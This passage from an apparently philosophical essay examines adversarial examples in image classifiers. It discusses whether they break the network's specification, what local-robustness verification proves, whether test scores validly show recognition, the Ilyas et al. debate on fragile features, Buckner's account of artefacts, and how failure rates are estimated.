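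Developers could put it back through the training data. They often add shifted, mirrored or darkened copies of their pictures, which helps with those particular changes. But they cannot add every small change. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 pictures, each made up of 3,072 values. If each value can change by up to 8 levels in either direction, it can take 17 levels, so a single picture has 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions (fewer if some values are close to black or white).

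Mądry and colleagues change the loss instead. They replace each term with its worst value within the budget:

(1/n) · Σ max L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ), where the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it by attacking each picture during training. They then adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked version. Training this way puts the requirement into the design specification, but only for changes of up to ε to the training pictures.

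Ortega and Maini would probably have called an adversarial example a robustness problem rather than a specification problem. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) reports that they sort safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance, and illustrates the first two with a robot vacuum cleaner. A robot that punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt again has a specification problem, while one that breaks a vase because it never encountered one in training has a robustness problem. An adversarial example resembles the vase case. But the term "robustness problem" only describes when the robot fails. Its designer presumably wanted the vase to stay whole, so the failure still breaks the ideal specification.

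### A factorial program and a learned network

In ordinary software, people can inspect each step from the intended purpose to the running program. Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014), in *On malfunctioning software*, trace these steps for a program that computes factorials, such as 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. The specification is to obtain the factorial of an integer. The function maps integers to integers. The algorithm returns 1 if the input is 0, and otherwise multiplies the input by the factorial of the next smaller number. A programmer writes this algorithm in C, and a computer with enough memory runs it.

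Floridi and colleagues mention one possible error, a sum where the algorithm should have a product. The program would still correctly return 1 for the input 0, but it would return 16 for the input 5. Anyone who compares the code with the specification can find the mistake, and the specification determines the right answer even for numbers that nobody has tried.

Ordinary specifications also have gaps. The number −1 is an integer but has no factorial, and given −1, the program would call itself with −2, −3 and so on without ever reaching 0. A careful reader can spot this gap and close it by adding the word "non-negative".

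Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, argue that a learned model has no proper functional specification level of its own. Someone states the function of a factorial program before it is implemented, whereas a learned model's function results from running a training program on data. Buda and colleagues therefore want to judge the model only as part of a system made up of the training sample, the training engine and the learned model. The training engine is ordinary software, so programmers can check whether it computes its gradients correctly.

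Judging the three together makes some errors easier to find. For example, anyone looking through the training sample could find the 50 mislabelled advertisements, which nobody would find by studying the weights.

By Turner's test, the engineer's requirement that the network recognise stop signs is still a specification for the learned model. She had it before training, and when the network misses a stop sign, she retrains the network and leaves the definition of a stop sign alone. But she lacks a version of the requirement precise enough to calculate the right answer for any grid of pixels. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, point out that writing one by hand would be no easier than programming a solution to the task directly, and people train networks because they can't program one.

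Looking at the whole system also leaves open which standard to apply. Buda and colleagues imagine a network that has learned to classify faces as male or female from pictures of men with masculine features and women with feminine ones. If it is then shown a man with feminine features, labeling him female would fit the training sample but be wrong, while labeling him male would be right but depart from the sample. Buda and colleagues allow that either output can count as a miscomputation, depending on the standard. For a stop sign the choice is easy, because the carmaker wants the network to identify the sign correctly, whether or not that fits the training sample.

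### Many networks fit the same data

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models with equal test scores but different behaviour elsewhere. Buda and colleagues note the same effect on individual inputs, where equally accurate models can contradict each other.

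*Goal Misgeneralization* describes an agent in a simulated world that earned rewards for visiting several places in the right order. During training, a second bot that knew the order sometimes accompanied it, and the agent learned to follow this bot and remember the route. The researchers then paired the agent with a bot that visited the places in the worst possible order. The agent kept following and did far worse than it would have done by moving at random, even though it could observe its own rewards. The rewards in training had all been correct, but they fitted "follow your partner" as well as "visit the places in the right order".

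A network that recognizes stop signs by a faint texture may get the same test score as one that recognizes them by their outline.

Underspecification cannot be the whole explanation, however, because ordinary training almost always produces a fragile network. If training picked at random from equally accurate networks, some fragile and some robust, developers could train twenty and keep the most robust. But Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool others trained separately, so these networks evidently learn much the same weakness.

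Networks that resist attack are usually somewhat less accurate on clean inputs. In the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, a developer who selects networks for accuracy ends up with fragile ones. To the extent that photographs resemble that task, the loss function omits the robustness requirement, and lowering the loss also makes the network less robust.

### Local robustness

The usual repair is to write the missing requirement as a formula. A network is locally robust at a picture x, with budget ε, if

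for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the predicted class of x′ equals the predicted class of x.

Geng and colleagues state the same condition in terms of scores. Let F(x)[i] be the network's score for label i on input x, and suppose the network gives x the label i. Then F(x′)[i] − F(x′)[j] must be greater than 0 for every x′ within the budget and every other label j.

Local robustness is as precise as the specification of the factorial program, and it doesn't require defining a stop sign. For the same reason, it is very weak on its own. A network that labels every picture "frog" is locally robust everywhere, with any budget. It is therefore useful only alongside a separate requirement that the label of x is correct.

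### What a verifier proves

An attack can show that a network is not locally robust, but a failed attack doesn't show that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs in a program but never show that there are none. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the formula for every picture within the budget at once.

A network with two pixels is small enough to verify by hand. Let both pixels, x₁ and x₂, have the value 0.5, and let the network have two neurons:

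h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

There are two labels, and the correct one leads by d = 0.3 − h₁ − h₂. For the unaltered picture, d is 0.3.

- **ε = 0.05.** The pixels can differ by at most 0.1, so neither neuron's output exceeds 0.1 and d is at least 0.1. The network is robust, and a few subtractions have proved it for infinitely many pictures.
- **ε = 0.1.** Each neuron's output can now reach 0.2, so the same reasoning shows only that d is at least −0.1. This proves nothing either way. But the two neurons are never active together. If x₁ is the larger pixel, h₂ is 0 and d is at least 0.1, and the other case is the mirror image. The network is robust after all.
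- **ε = 0.2.** The picture (0.7, 0.3) makes d equal to −0.1. It is an adversarial example.

Some verifiers for real networks only bound each neuron's value, which is fast but can fail to prove a property that is true. Others also split the problem into cases. Given enough time, they can determine whether the property holds, but each neuron that might be either active or inactive can double the number of cases.

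Geng and colleagues tested Marabou, a case-splitting verifier, on benchmarks from a 2021 competition. Their CIFAR-10 network had 2,568 neurons that could switch on or off, and they allowed 30 minutes for each attempt. They also tried a smaller network for handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. For one picture of a 1, Marabou found adversarial examples with three wrong labels and ran out of time on several other labels.

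Today's verifiers can do more than those results show, but guarantees for large, general systems still seem remote. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI with aviation, where the probability of catastrophic failure stays below one in a billion per flight hour. It concludes that AI developers are far from quantifying risk so precisely, and even further from strong guarantees. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says research is needed on how to build systems that are guaranteed to meet their specifications and how to verify that they do. Both documents are about AI systems in general, so they don't rule out complete proofs for small classifiers.

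### Pictures outside every neighbourhood

Even a perfect verifier proves only the formula it is given, which may guarantee very little about new pictures. Geng and colleagues measured the distance between every two pictures of the same digit in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of the ten digits, even the two most similar pictures were clearly more than 0.05 apart in the maximum norm, the largest budget in the 2021 competition. A developer could therefore prove local robustness around every training picture at that budget without covering any test picture.

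The maximum norm is partly responsible, because it measures only the largest change in any pixel. If someone writes the same digit one pixel further left, some pixels at the edge of the stroke go from black to white, and the distance is close to its maximum of 1. The proven neighbourhood of a training picture therefore contains that picture with faint patterns of noise added, and almost nothing that another person would write.

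Proofs around training pictures, whose right labels are known, don't cover new pictures, but a developer can also run the verifier on each new picture as it arrives. A successful proof then shows that the network gives the same label throughout that picture's neighbourhood. Nobody has checked whether the label is right, however, so the network may be consistently wrong there.

Geng and colleagues propose to describe the correct inputs by what happens inside the network. For each digit, they record which neurons are active for at least 99% of its training pictures and which are inactive for at least 99%. Using Marabou, they proved that the network labels every possible input with the pattern for 1 as a 1. Of the 1,135 test pictures of a 1, 959 have this pattern, and no test picture of another digit does. A looser pattern, made up of the neurons that behave the same way for all the training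 1s, covers 1,124 of the test pictures of a 1, but it also covers eight pictures of other digits, and the proof fails.

Covering 84% of the test pictures instead of none is a real advance in verification. Geng and colleagues also suggest that the pattern could, to some extent, serve as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in MNIST. By Turner's test, it looks more like a description, because they read it off the trained network. A network that had learned something else would have produced a different pattern and perhaps an equally good proof. Only the comparison with people's labels links the pattern to 1s, and it covers only the test set.

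### When a small change alters the right answer

Local robustness also assumes that no change within ε alters a picture's true class. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that a fixed ε can violate this assumption, so that the formula requires the same label for pictures whose true classes differ. A network that satisfies the formula is then excessively invariant, because its label stays the same when it should change.

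Suppose a classifier sorts X-ray pictures of welds into "cracked" and "intact", and its specification includes local robustness to changes of up to 8 brightness levels. In one picture, a hairline crack is 6 levels darker than the metal around it, so brightening the crack by 6 levels removes it from the picture. If the network correctly labels the original as cracked, the specification requires it to label the picture without a crack as cracked too.

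A crack that is 12 levels darker also makes correctness and local robustness conflict, although removing it would exceed the budget. A picture with the crack half as dark is 6 levels from both the cracked and the intact versions. A network that is correct and locally robust at both would have to give this picture two different labels. In general, no classifier can be both correct and locally robust at two pictures that belong to different classes and are no more than 2ε apart.

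Lowering ε does not always help, because the changes that measure smallest may not be the ones people consider smallest. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels. Fading it slightly, so that every pixel changes by 0.1, produces a change of Euclidean length 0.1 · √784 = 2.8, and the digit remains easy to read. Erasing the top bar of a 7 turns it into a 1, but if the bar is only seven fully bright pixels, the length of this change is √7, or about 2.65. Any Euclidean ε large enough to allow the harmless fading therefore also allows the change from 7 to 1.

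Other changes should not affect the network's output, yet lie far outside the perturbation budget. Geng and colleagues ask whether an image and a cropped version of it should count as similar. The University of Michigan team's stickers greatly changed a few regions of the stop sign, so a network could be locally robust at 8/255 and still misclassify the sign.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes the wider problem that an imperfect specification undermines any approach that certifies a system against it. For AI agents, it proposes keeping several plausible interpretations of the specification and blocking an action if the probability of violating any one of them is too high. In the weld example, this would mean treating a picture as suspect if any reasonable choice of ε and measure made its label doubtful.

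The objection is strongest for large budgets and for classes that differ only in faint details. It hardly applies to the failures on CIFAR-10. Changing each value by up to 8 levels does not turn a picture of a truck into a picture of a frog, and two photographs from different classes will very rarely agree to within 16 levels at all 3,072 values. For those pictures, local robustness is a reasonable but incomplete description of what people want.

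### What the attacked network breaks

Mądry and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 95.2% to 3.5% under attack, meets some statements of what it must do and breaks others:

| What the network must do | Result |
|---|---|
| Produce the scores that its weights and the arithmetic require | Meets it |
| Have a low average loss on the training pictures | Meets it |
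| Label at least 95% of the unaltered test pictures correctly | Meets it |
| Keep its label within 8/255 of each test picture | Breaks it for at least 91.7% of the pictures |
| Label any picture as a person with good eyesight would | Breaks it |

The 91.7% is the difference between the two accuracies, and a stronger attack could only raise it.

In Ortega and Maini's terms, this network meets its design specification, because its loss had no term for altered pictures. The failure reveals a gap between the design specification and the ideal one. If the developers instead trained the network with Mądry and colleagues' worst-case loss, resistance to small changes was part of the design. A successful attack with changes no larger than those allowed in training then shows that the network's behaviour falls short of the design as well. But training only lowers the average loss over the training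 pictures, so one successful attack on a new picture doesn't prove that the loss is high.

Unlike the other entries, local robustness is a requirement for the network only if someone has adopted it, for example in a contract. A researcher who tests a network for local robustness when it was never built to have it has measured a property of the network, but has not yet shown that the network violated anyone's written specification.

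Buda and colleagues would be lenient here, because on their user-centred account an unforeseen use is a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it. Their example is the ILOVEYOU virus of 2000, which stole passwords using macros, small programs that office software was meant to run. The software's makers later added the prohibition to the specification by blocking macros from the internet by default.

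This is a sensible rule for written specifications, but it gives too little weight to the wishes behind them. Even before a new version came out, the people who received the virus knew the software had done something they didn't want. An engineer who learns that her stop-sign network fails after an invisible change will conclude that she trained it on the wrong loss, even though the loss function never covered such changes.

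## Whether a high test score shows that the network does the intended task

The stop-sign network scored high on its test before anyone attacked it, and the engineer took that score as evidence that it recognises stop signs. Psychologists make a similar inference when they estimate people's intelligence from their answers to puzzles. They cannot observe intelligence directly, so they have developed ways to judge whether a test measures what they intend.

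### Construct validity

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies these methods to computer systems. A construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. Researchers operationalise it by choosing something observable, such as income, from which to infer it. This choice always involves assumptions. COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This definition leaves out people who reoffend without being arrested and includes innocent people whom the police arrest.

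Construct validity is how well a measurement captures the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven components, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarise. Four matter most for a classifier. Content validity requires a test to cover every relevant aspect of the construct. Convergent validity requires its scores to agree with other measurements of the same construct. Discriminant validity concerns what else the scores reflect, and predictive validity concerns whether they predict what the construct should influence.

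For a classifier, the construct is the ability to recognise the objects on its list, usually measured by accuracy on the test set. If recognising a truck includes recognising it after an invisible change, a test set of unaltered pictures lacks content validity because it leaves out part of that ability. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also differs greatly from accuracy on adversarially altered ones, which counts against convergent validity. A defender of the test could reply that the two scores measure different abilities, but would then have to say which ability is recognition.

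As with the bathroom scale, repeating the test would not expose the problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* links random errors to a measurement's reliability (how well repeated measurements agree) and systematic errors to its validity. An attacked network's errors are systematic because an ordinary classifier gives the same altered picture the same wrong label every time.

Engineers use "validation" for something else. They verify a braking system by checking that it meets its specification, and they validate it by checking that it does what its users need in the circumstances where they will use it. They are judging a product, whereas construct validity concerns an inference from a score. A carmaker could validate the braking system by driving it for a million kilometres without ever asking whether the network recognises anything. And a test could measure recognition perfectly even though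 the car stops too late because its brakes are weak. (Machine-learning developers also speak of a "validation set", which is just a set of examples for choosing settings during development.)

### From 95% to "recognises these objects"

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats a test score as a premise that supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions. Suppose a network labels 95% of 10,000 test pictures correctly. We can infer that it will do about as well on new pictures from the same source if the test pictures played no part in training, are independent random draws from that source, and are numerous enough. The standard error here is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so the accuracy on new pictures is very probably between 94.6% and 95.4%.

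Adversarial examples do not weaken the inference from a high test score to high accuracy on random draws. An attacker searches for pictures that the network gets wrong rather than drawing them at random, so the attacker can succeed even if the network is 95% accurate on random draws.

The conclusion that the network recognises these objects is stronger, because it implies that the label depends on the object and so stays the same as long as the object is clearly visible. The test score supports this only if we also assume that the cues that led to correct labels in the test are present whenever the object is. An attack is direct evidence against that assumption, because the label changes even though the truck is still clearly visible.

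The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues failed on adversarially altered versions of almost every picture, although the changes didn't make the objects any harder to recognise. A single failure would not matter much, since someone who accepts a good forgery can still recognise banknotes. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend narrowing the conclusion when the evidence does not support an assumption. Here the narrower conclusion would be that the network correctly labels about 95% of unaltered pictures from this source.

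Philosophers disagree about what validity is, but their accounts lead to a similar problem here. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), which is about tests of language models, describes one account in which a theory predicts how measurements of different constructs should correlate, and researchers check whether they do. A theory of object recognition would presumably predict that anything that recognises trucks in photographs also recognises them after an invisible change, but attacked networks don't. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss another account, on which a test is valid if the construct causes the scores. On that account, it matters whether the network labels trucks correctly because it recognises them or because of something else in the pictures.

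### Fragile features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, investigated what that something else might be. They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label:

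E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst change δ within the budget:

E[ min y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0, where the minimum is over all permitted changes δ

A non-robust feature is useful by the first definition, but its correlation with the label disappears or reverses under attack. The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues contains both robust and non-robust features. In the version worked out earlier, the average of the 10,000 weak features has a correlation of 0.95 with the label, and the strong feature has a correlation of 0.90. After shifts of 0.06, the average's correlation becomes −0.95, while the strong feature's falls only to 0.84. Ordinary training responds only to the correlations before the shifts.

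To find out whether real photographs contain useful features that are this fragile, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training picture, they chose a wrong class and used projected gradient descent to alter the picture, by at most 0.5 in Euclidean length, until the network assigned it to that class. They then labeled the altered picture with that class. To a person, the altered pictures look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on the original test set, which has unaltered pictures and correct labels.

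With the wrong classes chosen at random, the new network's accuracy was 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. On a simplified version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, accuracy was 87.9% after training on the relabelled pictures and 96.6% after training on the originals.

In a second version, the researchers always moved the label to the next class on the list, so every frog was labelled "horse" and every ship "truck". A network that relied on what is visible in these pictures, such as a frog's shape, would call frogs horses and get every frog in the test wrong. The new network still labelled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, and 64.4% of those from the simplified ImageNet. It must have learned from the small alterations, and the patterns it learned must also be present in ordinary photographs.

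Another experiment tested whether removing fragile features from the training pictures makes ordinary training produce a more robust network. Ilyas and colleagues used a network that they had already trained to resist attack. For each training picture, they changed an unrelated picture until the robust network's last layer before the output responded to it much as that layer did to the training picture. The resulting pictures therefore mainly contain the features that the robust network uses. As a control, they repeated the process with an ordinary network.

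| How Ilyas and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.25 | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Training against attacks, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary training, pictures rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

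Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks are vulnerable because they are sensitive to features that help them classify new pictures correctly. They argue that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. They also argue that attacks on one network often fool others because networks trained on similar data learn similar fragile features. In support, they found that the network designs that learned best from the relabelled pictures were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

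The results count against the test's discriminant validity, because a high score on CIFAR-10 can reflect patterns that no person would consider part of being a frog. But the experiments measure how much accuracy such patterns can support on their own, not how much of the original network's 95.3% accuracy depends on them. A network that has several cues, each sufficient to classify a picture, might still classify it correctly without one of those cues.

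### Leakage, errors and bugs

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several responses to these experiments in the online journal Distill, Goh (2019) suggests that the alterations might contain faint traces of robust features that the new network could learn from. He finds that such traces can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an accuracy of 88% when the wrong classes are random. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept in their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, that this can happen. Robust features are initially uncorrelated with random labels, so a small alteration can create a slight correlation. When every frog is labelled "horse", however, the robust features correlate strongly with the wrong answer, and a small alteration cannot reverse that. The 43.7% result is therefore more convincing, although it is lower.

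Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, shows that a network can learn to classify ordinary pictures by training on unaltered pictures that are all mislabelled. He sees the relabelling experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues give an example of how this could work. A mediocre classifier that associates green backgrounds with frogs will label a horse on grass as a frog. A second classifier trained on such errors will also associate green with frogs, and will get many real frogs right. They argue that Wallace's result supports their view, because the second classifier can do well on real pictures only if the first one's errors came from cues that are useful for classifying real pictures.

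Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, presents a more serious challenge. He built adversarial examples that fool one network without containing anything useful. Ordinary targeted attacks lower the loss of the network under attack, f, for the wrong label. Nakkiran also trained ten other networks, f₁ to f₁₀, and made the altered picture keep their loss low for the correct label y:

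minimise L(f, x′, wrong label) + average of L(fᵢ, x′, y) over the ten networks

This steers the attack away from features that the networks share. With a budget of 8/255, the attack still made the target network output the chosen wrong label 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary projected gradient descent. But the altered pictures produced the same wrong label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack.

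He then repeated the relabelling experiment, moving each label to the next class:

| Attack that altered the training pictures | New network gives the correct label | New network gives the next class |
|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With Nakkiran's pictures, the new network learned to recognise what a person would see and give it the wrong label. With the ordinary attack, it learned from both the visible content and the fragile features. The visible content had more influence here, although with a Euclidean budget of 2.5 the fragile features had slightly more, at 33.2% to 27.3%.

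Nakkiran also shows that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile features. He generated pictures that were entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. On a brightness scale from −1 to 1, a simple classifier could resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of them. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to alter its answer for almost every test picture. The network had been robust after the first pass through the data, but became fragile as it memorised the wrong labels, which forced it to give different answers to nearly identical pictures.

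Engstrom and colleagues reply that they claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so fixing bugs will not be enough to remove the problem. Nakkiran agrees that some come from useful features and others from bugs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that do not directly use fragile features of the data "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots of a particular set of weights.

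An attack that reverses a useful feature shows something about how the network got its test score, while an attack that exploits an adversarial bug shows only that the network is also sensitive to something else. A network could recognise trucks by their shape in every test picture and still misclassify slightly altered versions of those pictures because of such a bug. Robust accuracy counts both kinds of failure alike, so a robust accuracy of 0% does not by itself prove that the test score came from the wrong cues.

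### Whether the fragile features are shortcuts

In shortcut learning, a network learns to rely on a cue that leads to the right answer in the training and test data but has little to do with the task. For example, a network that has seen cows only on grass may learn to recognise grass and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A test may not reveal this if its pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, because the shortcut works on them too. Underspecification makes shortcut learning even harder to detect.

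Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that fragile features are shortcuts that work only for one way of learning. They point out that even a meaningless mark can be useful for classification if it always accompanies a label. They suggest that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn from pictures without labels. They tried three methods of learning without labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar internal descriptions to different versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in missing patches, and in diffusion modelling, it learns to remove noise.

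For each learning method, Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures rebuilt to contain mainly robust or mainly fragile features. They added a simple linear classifier to test how well the network's internal descriptions separated the classes, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across learning methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for fragile ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, fragile features had a ratio of 0.645 with ordinary supervised learning but 0.141 with diffusion modelling, while robust features had ratios of 0.880 and 0.861. Adversarial examples transferred well between networks of different designs that had learned from labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same.

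Calling the fragile features "not real" overstates this result. If accuracy on the original pictures is 90%, a ratio of 0.307 still means an accuracy of about 28%, well above the 10% that guessing gives on CIFAR-10. A pattern can also be a real property of photographs even if some learning methods never pick it up. But the result weakens the claim that the fragile features are a natural part of what makes something a picture of a frog. Scientists who cannot check an instrument against known answers often try several different instruments and trust the results that match, and robust features do much better than fragile ones by that standard.

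Li and colleagues also cast doubt on the other half of the original findings, that pictures with only robust features yield robust networks. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, a network ordinarily trained on such pictures was 12.37% accurate, and networks that used the other learning methods did worse. They conclude that the data cannot be the only source of the weakness. Ilyas and colleagues reported 48.20%, but they measured the size of the change to the picture differently, so the two figures do not directly contradict each other. Still, the later figure suggests that removing non-robust features from the data helps less than it first seemed.

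*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) offers a more favourable interpretation. Some fragile features may respond to small patterns that look meaningless alone but belong to larger, visible ones, such as a fine texture that occurs only in fur. Others may respond to accidents of the dataset that have no connection with anything visible, such as a trace left by one photographer's camera. A network that relies on fur texture is using part of what a cat looks like, so its score is better evidence of recognition than the score of a network that relies on camera traces. The relabelling experiment cannot distinguish between these networks, because both textures and camera traces would predict the label in the test set.

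A network that resists small changes to its input does not necessarily do the intended task either. For example, a network that identifies cows by the grass around them could have high robust accuracy, because grass is still recognizable after a change of eight brightness levels. Finding this shortcut requires pictures of cows in other places, which differ from the original pictures by more than an invisible perturbation allows.

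### Buckner's theory of artefacts

The dispute so far has been about whether fragile features are noise or real patterns. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Buckner (2020) proposes that some of these features may be artefacts in the scientific sense, systematic patterns that arise from the way an instrument processes its input. In a lens flare, for example, light scatters inside a camera lens and leaves a bright spot in the picture. A viewer might mistake the spot for an object in the sky, but one who knows its cause can use it to work out roughly where the sun was.

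Buckner's other example is the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers can approximate a signal that jumps between two levels by adding smooth waves, but the sum overshoots at the jump by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but doesn't remove it. In a recording of a heartbeat, the overshoot could help a doctor time the beat, because it marks where the jump is. It would mislead an engineer who used its height to set a pacemaker's voltage. Whether the pattern informs or misleads people therefore depends on what they use it for and whether they know where it comes from.

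Buckner connects this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain future time, or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect future emeralds to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution has shaped people to notice the similarities that were useful to their ancestors, which gives them some reason to trust properties like green. But he also expected mature sciences to abandon these similarities when others worked better. Buckner suggests that deep networks may have found some of those others. If so, people's inability to see a feature is a poor reason to reject it.

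This is a good argument against dismissing fragile features as noise, and the relabelling experiment supports it. It is less successful at defending the inference from a test score to recognition. Suppose the stop-sign network relies on an artefact, and somebody discovers how it arises. The engineer could then limit her claim to pictures in which the artefact accompanies stop signs, such as unaltered pictures from one type of camera. Her inference would be valid, but only because she had weakened its conclusion. The network would still respond to the artefact in the same way if an attacker put it into a picture of an empty road.

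The feature might instead be a real pattern that human eyes cannot detect, just as some birds see colours that people cannot. But if an attacker can remove the pattern and leave the stop sign untouched, then detecting the pattern is not the same as detecting a stop sign. The same is true of Cappelen and Dever's property S.

The defence works better for some of the scientific tasks that interest Buckner most. AlphaFold predicts how proteins fold, and scientists can check its predictions against laboratory measurements. How a protein looks to people does not matter, so a feature they cannot understand is good enough if it predicts the fold wherever scientists need a prediction. Road signs are different because they are designed for people to see. If drivers can plainly see a stop sign, a network that fails to detect it is wrong, however well its features predicted labels before.

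### How people see altered pictures

The case against the network depends on the assumption that small changes to a picture don't affect how people recognise objects. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues tested this by showing people altered pictures for less than a tenth of a second and asking them to choose between two classes. They had made the alterations using a group of networks and no information about the viewers. People chose the wrong class more often when the picture was altered. In one example, which Buckner reproduces, people often took an altered cat for a dog. The alterations had less effect when they were turned upside down before being added, which suggests that they did more than make the objects harder to see.

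This experiment shows that some alterations designed for networks also affect human vision, but not whether they do so for the same reason. Some of the changes may have made the cat look slightly more like a dog in ways that anyone could see, and those would not be the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. People also had very little time. A driver who looks at a sign for two seconds can look again at any part that seems odd, whereas a standard image classifier processes the picture once.

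According to Buckner, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people nonsense images that networks confidently label as particular objects, and asked which label a computer would choose. For most of the images, people picked the network's label more often than chance. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the networks capture what an image looks like to people, but have no way to distinguish what something looks like from what it is. A person can see that a cloud looks like a dog and still call it a cloud, but a classifier with the label "dog" and without the label "cloud" can't label it a cloud.

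That explanation is plausible for nonsense images that somewhat resemble their label. It does not extend easily to a picture of a truck that a network classifies as a frog after an invisible change, because a person would see nothing froglike in it. Choosing correctly from a short list more often than chance is also weak agreement, since it could happen even if people and networks used mostly different cues with a little overlap.

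In 2020, Firestone applied psychologists' distinction between competence and performance to the general problem. Competence is what someone is able to do, and performance is what they do on a particular occasion. A person with a sore throat may be unable to speak but has not forgotten the language. Firestone argues that researchers should place similar constraints on people and machines before concluding that either lacks an ability. In the usual adversarial test, the constraints are very different. The network receives exact pixel values, but people's eyes cannot register changes of a few brightness levels. People therefore pass partly because they cannot see the alteration, so their success is weaker evidence than it seems that they understand trucks better than the network does.

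If this fully explained the network's failure, the network should recognise the truck once the alteration is removed. The random noise that Malik and colleagues added to pictures restored correct answers only against attackers who did not know about it. Nakkiran's adversarial bugs fit Firestone's distinction well, since they interfere with a network whose correct answers may depend on other cues. The relabelling experiment fits it less well, because the patterns that an attacker manipulates are enough on their own to produce many of the correct answers on ordinary pictures. An engineer who blocked those patterns to protect the network's performance might also remove part of what produced its score.

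## How a network can be reliable on average and fail in the worst case

A high test score is good evidence of how often a network labels ordinary pictures of stop signs correctly, though it may not prove that the network recognises stop signs. That evidence is enough for many engineers, who call a system reliable if it will very probably do its job under the stated conditions. They can estimate that probability without knowing how the system works inside.

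### Estimating a failure rate

Hong, Lian and colleagues explain in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) that measuring reliability requires deciding what counts as a failure, how to measure time and which environment to assume. They propose measuring time by the number of calls for a learned model and by the miles driven for a self-driving car. They list adversarial attacks among the causes of failure, along with poor data and inputs that differ from the training set.

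Suppose that the stop-sign network labels 10,000 test pictures without a single error. Its failure rate need not be zero. If it fails on a share p of all such pictures, and the test pictures are independent draws, the probability of seeing no failure is

(1 − p)^10,000

This equals 0.05 when p is about 0.0003. A network with a failure rate of 0.03% or more would therefore pass the test at most one time in twenty, so the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives the same answer. By this rule, showing that an aircraft meets the standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion flight hours with no catastrophic failure.

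Small failure rates also add up over many pictures. A network that fails on 0.03% of pictures has only a 74% chance of labelling all of the next 1,000 correctly.

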